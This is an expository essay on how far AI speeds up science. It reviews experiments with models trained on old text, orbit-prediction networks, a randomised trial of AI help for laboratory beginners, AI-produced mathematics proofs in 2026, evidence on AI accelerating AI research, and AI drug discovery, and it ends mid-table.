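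The third condition also depends on the method, so no one can check it in advance. The first AlphaFold wasn't useful even with over 29,000 structures, but the second reached most of its accuracy with 10,000. Better methods could reduce the amount of data needed again, and some problems that now seem to lack data may already have enough.

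## Experiments on whether AI can form theories and guide laboratory work

AlphaFold and GraphCast predict well without providing a theory of proteins or weather. To test whether an AI could also come up with a theory, Hassabis has suggested training a language model only on text from before 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein finished in 1915. This "Einstein test" wouldn't work on ordinary chatbots, because they were trained on many explanations of relativity and nobody could tell insight from memory. Science also needs people who can get experiments to work, and a trial in a real laboratory has measured how much AI helps beginners do that.

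### Models that have read only old books

A strict Einstein test would take a lot of organising. A committee of experts would choose a discovery without telling the AI's developers, and collect everything people knew before it. The AI would get a problem that puzzled scientists at the time, with no hint about which facts later turned out to matter. It could ask for experiments, and the experts would supply the results if scientists of the period could have obtained them. To pass, it would have to produce a theory equivalent to the historical one or better.

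The first attempts were much simpler. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from before 1900. It has 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Hla gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a summary of a *Nature* feature, one of its answers described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets. But the model didn't develop this idea, and it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

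Even the one promising answer is weak evidence. Books from before 1900 contain Newton's theory that light consists of particles, so the suggestion may not have been new. A model that produces enough plausible physics will sometimes seem prescient to readers who know later physics. Hla even gave the model Einstein's idea that acceleration mimics gravity, as a thought experiment about a lift, and it still didn't reach general relativity.

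Two larger models were trained only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built one with 7.24 billion parameters from 54 billion tokens. They tested its language ability and its knowledge of events after 1913, but not whether it could make discoveries.

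Levine and colleagues ran a small test of originality. They showed Talkie a few programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. All its correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, the researchers gave it a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is much easier than discovering relativity, but it suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse a procedure. Larger models of this kind did slightly better.

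### Why failing the Einstein test shows so little

Luo and colleagues also gave several models multiple-choice science questions from a standard school-level test. Most questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Parameters | Latest text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| Luo and colleagues' model | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
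| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder school questions, so its failure to discover quantum mechanics is unsurprising. The scores are a little unfair to the old-text models because some questions assume modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues compared Talkie with a model that had the same design and amount of computing but learned from the modern web. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap between their scores.

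The rest of the gap is probably due largely to the training text, most of which machines transcribed from scanned pages, often badly. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The selection of texts is also poor for learning physics. Only 0.13% of Luo and colleagues' text comes from their collection of scientific papers, and nearly all the rest is library books. Both groups used almost entirely English sources, while much of the physics Einstein read was in German.

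More old text exists. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT but far less capable than current systems. With today's training methods, there may not be enough writing from before 1911 to train a really capable model for the Einstein test.

Einstein managed with much less text. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 1.3 billion words in 30 years, less than a tenth of what Hla's model was trained on. Einstein also learned from what he saw, from teachers and from his job examining patents. So "too little data" here means too little for a learner with poor sample efficiency. A superintelligence might be more efficient, and these experiments can't show how it would do.

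Leaked modern text causes the opposite problem, because it can make a success look better than it is. When someone asked an earlier, smaller version of Talkie who was US president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal. Facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany also leaked into the full version. Modern text gets in through misdated documents and through modern introductions or footnotes in old books. Newer transcription software can also insert modern facts by mistake.

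Modern knowledge can also leak in when researchers train the model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to judge Talkie's answers, and the smaller version answered in listicles after this stage. Luo and colleagues were stricter, building their training answers only from words in a particular old document and a short list of common words like "the". They also measured how surprising 2,344 historical events were to the models. Events after the cutoff were more surprising to models trained on old text, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat, so the cutoffs work at least roughly.

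*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, proposes a different design that avoids the shortage of old text. The researchers remove the technical vocabulary from a known discovery and ask a modern model to solve the underlying problem. This does not limit how capable the model can be, but the model may still recognise the discovery.

### Predicting orbits without finding Newton's law

Researchers can avoid both leaks and shortages by simulating the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, generated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it hadn't seen. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, using the rule that planets move in ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses by a force. Vafa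 and colleagues wanted to know whether their network had also gone from predicting orbits to explaining them.

They gave it some extra training, this time to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Then they used software to search for the formula that best matched its answers. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the best match to the network's answers was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). For another it was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). All five samples gave different formulas, and none made physical sense. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

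The comparison model had an advantage. Heavy and light planets follow almost the same path around a sun, so the orbits contained very little information about the planets' masses. No network could therefore have got the size of every force right, but a network that had found Newton's law would at least have made the force weaken with the square of the distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were next to each other. It never learned this well, and its representation of a circular orbit resembled four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary coordinates and added small errors during training to teach the network to cope with its own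 mistakes. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did.

To get from Kepler to Newton, they shortened its memory. Over a small time step Δt, Newton's law gives a planet's next position approximately as

r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_previous − (Δt)²·GM·r_now/|r_now|³,

where r is now the planet's position measured from the sun, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the sun's pull. A network that can see dozens of past positions can fit an ellipse to them and extend it. One that sees only the last couple has to find another way, and the easiest is to work out the pull. Liu and colleagues found that networks with short memories did develop an internal representation of the force.

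So better design led a network to Newton's law when training on 20 billion tokens had not, although Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits, in which every sun had the same mass. They also knew Newton's law when they chose the restrictions and checked which network had found it. In a field with no accepted theory, nobody could do that check. Accurate predictions of orbits wouldn't show which network had the better theory either, because ellipses also predict orbits well. Newton's law is better mainly because it's simple and also covers tides and falling apples. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on both the orbit experiment and the mug-shot study, argues that researchers should judge AI systems on the simplicity and range of their theories as well as their accuracy, 张 reports. A superintelligence could presumably build thousands of networks with different restrictions and look for the one that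 explained the most.

Zahavy thinks language models have a deeper problem. He divides reasoning into deduction, which draws conclusions from premises; induction, which finds general rules in many examples; and abduction, which proposes a new explanation. He doubts that induction could have produced general relativity, and argues that deduction couldn't have, because it needs the theory's axioms as premises. He thinks a language model could have deduced the rest from Einstein's assumptions, but is "structurally incapable" of coming up with them. He suggests giving AI realistic simulations of the physical world to think with, much as Einstein imagined falling.

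The experiments so far don't support a claim as strong as "structurally incapable". Hla's model was too weak to be a fair test, and Liu and colleagues got a standard type of network to represent forces after fairly simple changes. Mullainathan thinks AI proofs in mathematics have introduced some small new concepts, but still mostly combine ideas from the existing literature. Zahavy may be right that inventing axioms is the hardest step for AI, but it was hard for people too, and took Einstein eight years with help.

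### A theory-building contest with social scientists

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 language models with 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students on theorizing about what makes an academic paper more likely to discuss racial or gender inequality. Participants chose the factors they expected to matter most from a fixed list, which included the estimated share of women among the authors and whether the paper appeared in a social science journal. They predicted the direction of each factor's effect, drew a diagram of causes and wrote an explanation. They also predicted interactions, meaning pairs of factors whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. After seeing the patterns that machine learning had found in a large set of papers, they could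 revise their theories.

A score of 1 means perfect agreement with those patterns, 0 is the score expected from guessing, and −1 means complete disagreement. The pooled columns show each group's score when Li and colleagues combined its predictions.

| Task | Average person | Average AI | People pooled | AIs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single factors | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Gender, single factors | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
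| Race, interactions | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Gender, interactions | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

Individually, the AIs did as well as people or better, and much better on interactions for race. On interactions for gender, almost everyone did no better than guessing, but the 17 people who had published on inequality averaged 0.12. Li and colleagues warn against reading much into that result.

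People gained more than AIs from pooling their predictions. On single factors for race, pooling raised the human score by 0.17 and the AI score by only 0.06. The human lead on single factors remained when the two crowds were the same size, so having more people doesn't explain it. The AIs' theories were much more alike. When Li and colleagues grouped the written explanations by meaning, at least 92% of the AIs' fell into a dense central cluster, compared with at most 32% of the people's. The AIs were 25 different models. Copies of a single model might be even more alike, so a superintelligence might have to deliberately make its copies think differently.

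The AIs also wrote more than twice as much as people and drew more complicated diagrams. Human judges who didn't know which theories came from AI rated the AI theories more highly. But more complicated theories didn't predict the patterns any better, so some of the complexity was unnecessary. This makes it harder to pick out good AI theories by reading them.

After seeing the results, the AIs changed their explanations about 42% more than people did. People changed theirs more when their predictions had been wrong, as they should, but the AIs changed theirs by about the same amount either way. Li and colleagues suspect that the models were writing a new answer each time instead of correcting an old belief.

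The contest is decent evidence that AI can compete with academics at guessing how known variables are related, but it was quite far from an Einstein test. Thinking of a variable that nobody had considered would be closer to what Einstein did, and neither side had to do that because other researchers had chosen the factors. The benchmark was a set of correlations, which can't show whether anyone's causal theory was true. The typical participant spent a little over two hours on the contest, and most had never published on the subject.

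### Beginners in a real laboratory

Know-how is harder to test on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers ran the trial mainly because they were concerned that AI might help untrained people acquire dangerous biological skills. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks, with safety training but no technical instruction. Half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

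Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core set of three tasks, a difference well within what chance would produce. AI may have helped with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with it and 55% without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Across all the tasks, people with AI tended to get further even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues' combined estimate is that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

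The trial can't rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models tested are also well over a year old, and newer ones might do better.

One possible explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, meaning unwritten skills like those of Zeiss's mirror makers, and some of the evidence fits. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it's easier to copy a movement than to follow a description of one. Over time, the AI users also became less convinced that the models were helping, while the people without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

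But the models also made plain factual mistakes. On one task that required precise technical choices, people with AI asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. An experienced biologist would notice such an error, but a beginner may not. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a mentor, but it was the easier part for people who had only the internet. So some of what looks like tacit knowledge is available in videos, and the beginners were held back partly by a lack of ordinary knowledge that a better model could supply.

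The trial also tested on-screen advice to people who had never done the work. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, so the models often had no image of what had gone wrong. A superintelligence might teach the same skills much faster if it watched through a camera, or learn them much faster if it controlled its own robots. But learning them would still take some practice, whereas Liu and colleagues got their network from Kepler to Newton by thinking harder about its design, without any new observations.

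## AI results in mathematics, algorithms and AI research

Mathematicians hardly ever need new observations, so their field comes closest to showing what extra thinking achieves by itself. DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that in pure mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science, the problem, the attempted solutions and the decisive check can all be on a computer. An AI can try something, find out whether it worked and try again without waiting for cells to grow or a telescope to become free.

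For some problems, checking an answer is almost trivial. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes unsolved problems whose answers a program can check. One asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and columns filled with +1 and −1 so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, but a computer can check one in about a second because it only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows.

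Mathematics doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of thinking, because AI systems also need computing power and have learned from centuries of published work. But human mathematicians had the same publications, so the difference between their results and those of AI systems comes mostly from what each can do with them.

### How a proof checker works

Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so a program can't verify them by testing each case. The proof itself has to be checked, and a computer can do this if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs.

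Suppose a mathematician wants to use Lean, a proof assistant, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. She first writes the claim using exact definitions, where "even" means "twice some whole number". Her two numbers are then 2m and 2n. She proposes m + n as the whole number whose double is the sum, and cites the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from an axiom, a definition or a theorem it has already checked. If she cites a rule that doesn't apply, Lean rejects the proof. She can write "sorry" in place of a step she hasn't worked out, but Lean flags it. When OpenAI released ten proofs in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry".

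A proof that passes Lean's check can still prove the wrong claim if the version written in Lean differs from what mathematicians meant. People therefore have to read the claim and its definitions, but they can skip the argument. For OpenAI's ten August results, this meant reading 12 statements instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Lean also helps an AI while it works, because error messages show which step failed.

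### The record of 2026

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the August results cost about $2,000 in total to find, at the prices OpenAI charges for a public model. Each problem had been open for at least ten years. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which followed in September, took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing, according to a *Scientific American* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

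On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. At that point 42% had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

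More famous problems were solved in November. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how an AI proved a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, had posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is in effect the claim that the prime numbers are distributed about as evenly as they could be.

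djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. The answer was 32 in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most in any earlier year was four. At an annual rate, 32 in six months is 16 times the previous record and about 70 times the previous average. That is well above the ceilings in Jones's model for fields with expensive experiments, though below the one for a field that is mostly thinking. It also beats the tenfold speed-up that Duraisamy considered plausible for pure mathematics.

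This pace can't last on the same list, because the list would run out within about a year and the remaining problems are probably harder. A count of famous problems is also weak evidence about the rest of mathematics. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, judged in its August assessment, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), that mathematics had probably sped up but that the speed-up was hard to measure. The results since August make it much safer to say that mathematics has sped up, though the speed-up still seems hard to measure.

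### Two proofs about what nobody can compute

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows 1 2 and 3 4, the determinant is 1·4 − 2·3 = −2 and the permanent is 1·4 + 2·3 = 10. Gil (2026) gives a larger example in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, with the numbers 1 to 9 in three rows, where the determinant is 0 and the permanent is 450.

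The formulas for the determinant and the permanent differ only in their signs. For a table with n rows, each formula has n! products when written out in full, which is over two billion billion when n is 20. Shortcuts can compute the determinant in a number of steps that grows only as a modest power of n. Nobody had found such a shortcut for the permanent, and the new proofs show that none exists that uses only addition and multiplication.

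Anthropic's proof gives a minimum number of steps of about

e^(c·(ln n)^(4/3)) = n^(c·(ln n)^(1/3)),

where c is a constant. The power of n keeps growing as n grows, so no fixed power is ever enough. It grows extremely slowly, though. Doubling it means going from a table with 1,000 rows to one with 10^24. The best known method takes roughly 2^n steps, so there is still an enormous gap between what mathematicians can do and what they have proved impossible.

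Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that both proofs first compress the problem and then use diagonalization. This method, one of the oldest in the subject, builds something that differs from every item on a list. Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, an ambitious programme that Ketan Mulmuley developed to attack a closely related question. Proving VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP, because an ordinary computer can manipulate the individual digits of a number in ways that addition and multiplication don't allow. Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP only from 95% to 96%.

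The next day OpenAI settled how fast two n-by-n tables of numbers can be multiplied. The method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes about n^2.81, and researchers spent the following decades looking for the lowest possible power, called ω. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. OpenAI's October release included a method that reaches 9/4, and the November proof shows that no method can do better.

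Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues had often told him they were extremely confident ω was exactly 2. He doubted it, but hadn't expected proving that ω is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. So the AI corrected a common belief among experts, which is more than finishing what they had nearly worked out. Both theorems also apply to any future intelligence, so even a superintelligence won't find a method for multiplying tables with a power below 9/4.

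### Faster algorithms and larger networks

New algorithms appeared in the same months. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps for n numbers, and researchers had widely assumed that no method could get the exponent below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) refuted this by lowering the exponent to 1.9992. In it, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplify and strengthen a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. For a list of a billion numbers, the new method saves less than 2% of the steps, and its overheads would probably cancel the saving. The result matters because computer scientists had relied on the assumption to argue that many other problems couldn't be solved faster.

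People outside the AI companies are also getting results of this kind. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Aaronson quotes them as saying that the AI model GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Aaronson's wife had worked on the problem for about two years.

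The goal of the degree–diameter problem is to connect as many computers as possible when each has a limited number of cables and any message must arrive within a limited number of hops. With three cables and two hops, a computer can reach at most 3 others directly and 6 more through them, so the network can't have more than 10, and a network of exactly 10 exists. For most larger limits nobody knows the best answer, and volunteers keep a table of the largest network found for each of 126 combinations of cable and hop limits. DeBardeleben counted 192 new records set between the start of 2026 and 7 October, in 80 of the 126 combinations.

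The count is suggestive, but earlier record-keeping was patchy, and DeBardeleben doesn't claim that AI caused the increase. A searcher can also break the same record several times by small margins, and the 80 combinations averaged 2.4 records each. Still, anybody can verify a new record by counting cables and hops, so the improvements themselves are beyond dispute.

### Why nine in ten problems stayed open

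OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of the 4,000 problems and fully solved about 6%. The most likely explanation for most of the rest is that the model didn't reason well enough or for long enough, though some of these may be impossible to prove or disprove from the usual axioms. A shortage of data can't explain the failures, since there was no data to collect.

The average result took only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most results came from one prompt to one agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent between about $1,000 and $11,000 for each problem on which it made progress. A mathematician's monthly salary would be in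 that range.

Greater effort does seem to make harder results possible. One October paper proved a partial result toward the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI says this result didn't come from its standard procedure. Mathematicians use a standard formula to estimate how many primes are below a number x. The paper proved that the formula's error is at most roughly x^(7/8), whereas the full hypothesis lowers this bound to roughly x^(1/2). When x is 10^16, these bounds are about 100 trillion and 100 million. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it a result "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis came about six weeks later.

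All this suggests that the marginal return to intelligence in mathematics is still high, even at the level of the best current systems. The 9% figure is weak evidence, since it depends on which problems OpenAI chose. In an earlier announcement, OpenAI reported a success rate of 45%.

### Counterexamples and borrowed ideas

AI might succeed mainly through brute-force search. Such a search should be good at finding counterexamples, since a single network that breaks a claim about all networks, for example, is enough to refute it. If search were AI's main strength, counterexamples would make up an unusually large part of its results.

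Counterexamples are a minority of AI results in mathematics. Leech and colleagues count 78 among the 372 problems, or 21%. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The difference is too small to show that AI is worse at finding counterexamples, but these shares make it hard to believe that AI can do little else.

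A better sceptical argument is that the proofs mostly recombine known ideas, and there is some evidence for this. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He found that OpenAI's model had used this trick, and two papers based on it, to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". The October paper on primes likewise describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

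Recombining known techniques has gone further than most people expected. It resembles what Swanson did with fish oil, except that a mathematician can check the connection at once instead of waiting for a clinical trial. A system that remembers every published technique has a great many combinations to try, and any human specialist knows only a small part of them. The results are therefore strong evidence for the value of breadth and speed, but weaker evidence that AI can invent concepts as new as Einstein's.

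### Choosing questions and absorbing answers

Finding a proof used to take so long that the steps around it hardly mattered, but now they matter a lot. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026), Dave Anderson, a mathematician at Ohio State University, describes the new procedure. A mathematician gives an AI a problem that a respected colleague has published, adds some encouragement, and waits an hour or two. A list of open problems was once an invitation to years of work, but Anderson now calls it a "bullseye painted on your field". Questions worth asking are now scarce, and mathematicians supplied all the well-known ones that AI has answered so far.

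Reading the answers takes even longer. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that Alpöge's four-page announcement came with 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading one line per second for eight hours a day, a person would need 590 days to finish. According to METR, submissions to the main preprint server had already doubled within a year in some areas by August. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences where people can try to understand the results.

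In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) said he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expected uses to follow once the relevant mathematicians had understood the new ideas, unless people left the understanding to AI as well.

That exception matters for judging a superintelligence, which could use its own theorems without waiting for human readers. The October release shows early signs of this. Four other papers in it cite the one on primes, and another, on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new papers in the release. So the slow absorption of results may not limit the growth of mathematics for long, though it does limit how fast people learn it.

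### Does AI speed up AI research?

Experiments in AI research are also digital, and a program can score many of them, but they use scarce computing power. Whitfill and Wu's data were not enough to determine how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power, and the companies' own reports now give conflicting evidence.

Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, but one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

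According to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom The News International calls DeepMind's chief, named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's recent gains in an interview published on 29 November. Recursive self-improvement means AI that helps build its successors.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI figures reported by DeBardeleben. Its staff were also contributing code faster, and each active experimenter was running a record number of experiments. OpenAI calls the measurements preliminary and says that extra computing power may explain part of the rise in experiments.

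These reports conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI measured the amount of work done and DeepMind's index measures its results. Suppose that progress is the equally weighted harmonic mean of thinking and computing power, and that computing power stays fixed. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, 3.1 extra workdays would make progress about 1.6 times as fast. If it were worth a quarter as much, progress would be about 1.3 times as fast, an increase that could easily go undetected in a noisy index.

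Kavukcuoglu could be right that AI was a major factor even if the trend barely changed. If improvements get harder to find, as Jones thinks they do for computer chips, a company may need more and more help just to keep up its usual pace. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking several weeks after the October report, during a run of fast releases. But an interview about a company's products is weaker evidence than its measurements, and DeepMind's explanation for its one above-trend model fits the idea that computing power is the bottleneck.

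AI could ease that bottleneck by reducing the amount of computation needed. Training a model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and for tables with 10,000 rows, n^(9/4) is a thousand times smaller than n³. That comparison leaves out overheads, which are usually so large in methods of this kind that the methods save computation only on tables far bigger than anyone uses. Choosing better experiments may save more, but OpenAI's figures don't show whether its agents do this, because they give the number of experiments and not how much researchers learn from each one.

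## AI results in drugs, materials and other laboratory sciences

Running more experiments doesn't always bring more discoveries, as drug research shows. Scannell and Bosley (2016) report in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that drug companies became much better at making and testing molecules between 1950 and 2010, yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold. So far AI has mostly sped up the early stages of drug research, where older technologies had also brought the largest gains.

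### One drug from target to trial

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, the molecule in the body that it acts on, and then to design a compound that blocks it. Going from the target to a candidate ready for safety testing took about 18 months. Human trials began in early 2022, and the main results of a small Phase 2 trial came in late 2024.

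In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published widely used estimates of the usual times and failure rates in drug development. Their figures start once a company has chosen a target.

| Stage | Typical time | Share of projects that continue | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule that acts on the target | 1 year | 80% | Much faster in some projects |
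| Improving the molecule | 3.5 years | 64% | Much faster in some projects |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1 year | 69% | Little change |
| Phase 1 (is it safe in people?) | 1.5 years | 54% | Little change in length |
| Phase 2 (does it seem to work?) | 2.5 years | 34% | Little change in length |
| Phase 3 (does it work in a large trial?) | 2.5 years | 70% | Little change in length |
| Review by the regulator | 1.5 years | 91% | Little change |

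By these figures, a successful project takes 13.5 years, and about one in 24 projects succeeds. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* quotes different figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which about 70% of drugs get through Phase 1, 33% through Phase 2 and 25% to 30% through Phase 3. The two sets of figures differ widely for Phase 3, but in both, about two thirds of drugs fail in Phase 2, which is usually the first serious test of whether a drug helps patients.

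Finding and improving a molecule takes 4.5 of the 13.5 years. If AI cut that to 18 months, the whole process would be about 1.3 times as fast, and if AI made it instant, 1.5 times. Agrawal and colleagues quote Hassabis as saying that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. That may be achievable for the design work, but most of the ten years is spent on testing.

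AI could help more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. Doubling the share that pass Phase 2 would roughly double the number of new drugs from the same number of trials. There is little evidence so far on whether AI can do this. A 2024 review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase 1, which is well above average, but only about 40% had passed Phase 2, which is close to normal. Very few had reached Phase 2, so the 40% figure could easily change. For now it looks as if AI is better at designing molecules that people can tolerate than at working out which targets matter in a disease.

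### Where AI-designed drugs stand in late 2026

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. One earlier candidate was dropped in Phase 1 and another failed an early Phase 2 trial. Rentosertib did better in its trial of 71 patients. After 12 weeks, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people.

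Of the drugs credited to AI, the closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. The FDA should decide on it in early 2027. People disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. It also acts on TYK2, a protein that an approved psoriasis drug already targeted. Approval would therefore be good evidence that computers can help design an excellent molecule, but not that AI can find a new way to treat a disease.

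### Why better predictions beat faster screening

Scannell and Bosley list some of the improvements that failed to make drugs cheaper to develop. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster. Yet the cost per approved drug doubled about every nine years, and candidates were more likely to fail in trials than in the 1970s.

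Their model treats drug research as a series of filters. Suppose that A of the starting candidates would eventually win approval and U wouldn't. After the discovery, preclinical and clinical filters, the ratio of good candidates to bad ones is

(A/U) × (TPR_D/FPR_D) × (TPR_P/FPR_P) × (TPR_C/FPR_C),

where TPR is the share of good candidates that a filter lets through and FPR is the share of bad ones. If there is one good candidate for every 10,000 bad ones, and each filter passes half the good and a twentieth of the bad, each filter improves the ratio tenfold. The survivors then include one good candidate for every ten bad ones.

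How well a test filters drug candidates depends on its predictive validity, the correlation between how candidates score in the test and how they would do in patients. Scannell and Bosley found that a change of 0.1 in this correlation can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates a company can screen.

A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose a company screens many molecules and picks the one that scores best. If scores and true quality both follow bell curves, the winner's expected quality is the correlation between score and quality multiplied by the expected top score. The table gives this expected quality in standard deviations above the average molecule.

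| Correlation with results in patients | 1,000 molecules | 10,000 molecules | 100,000 molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
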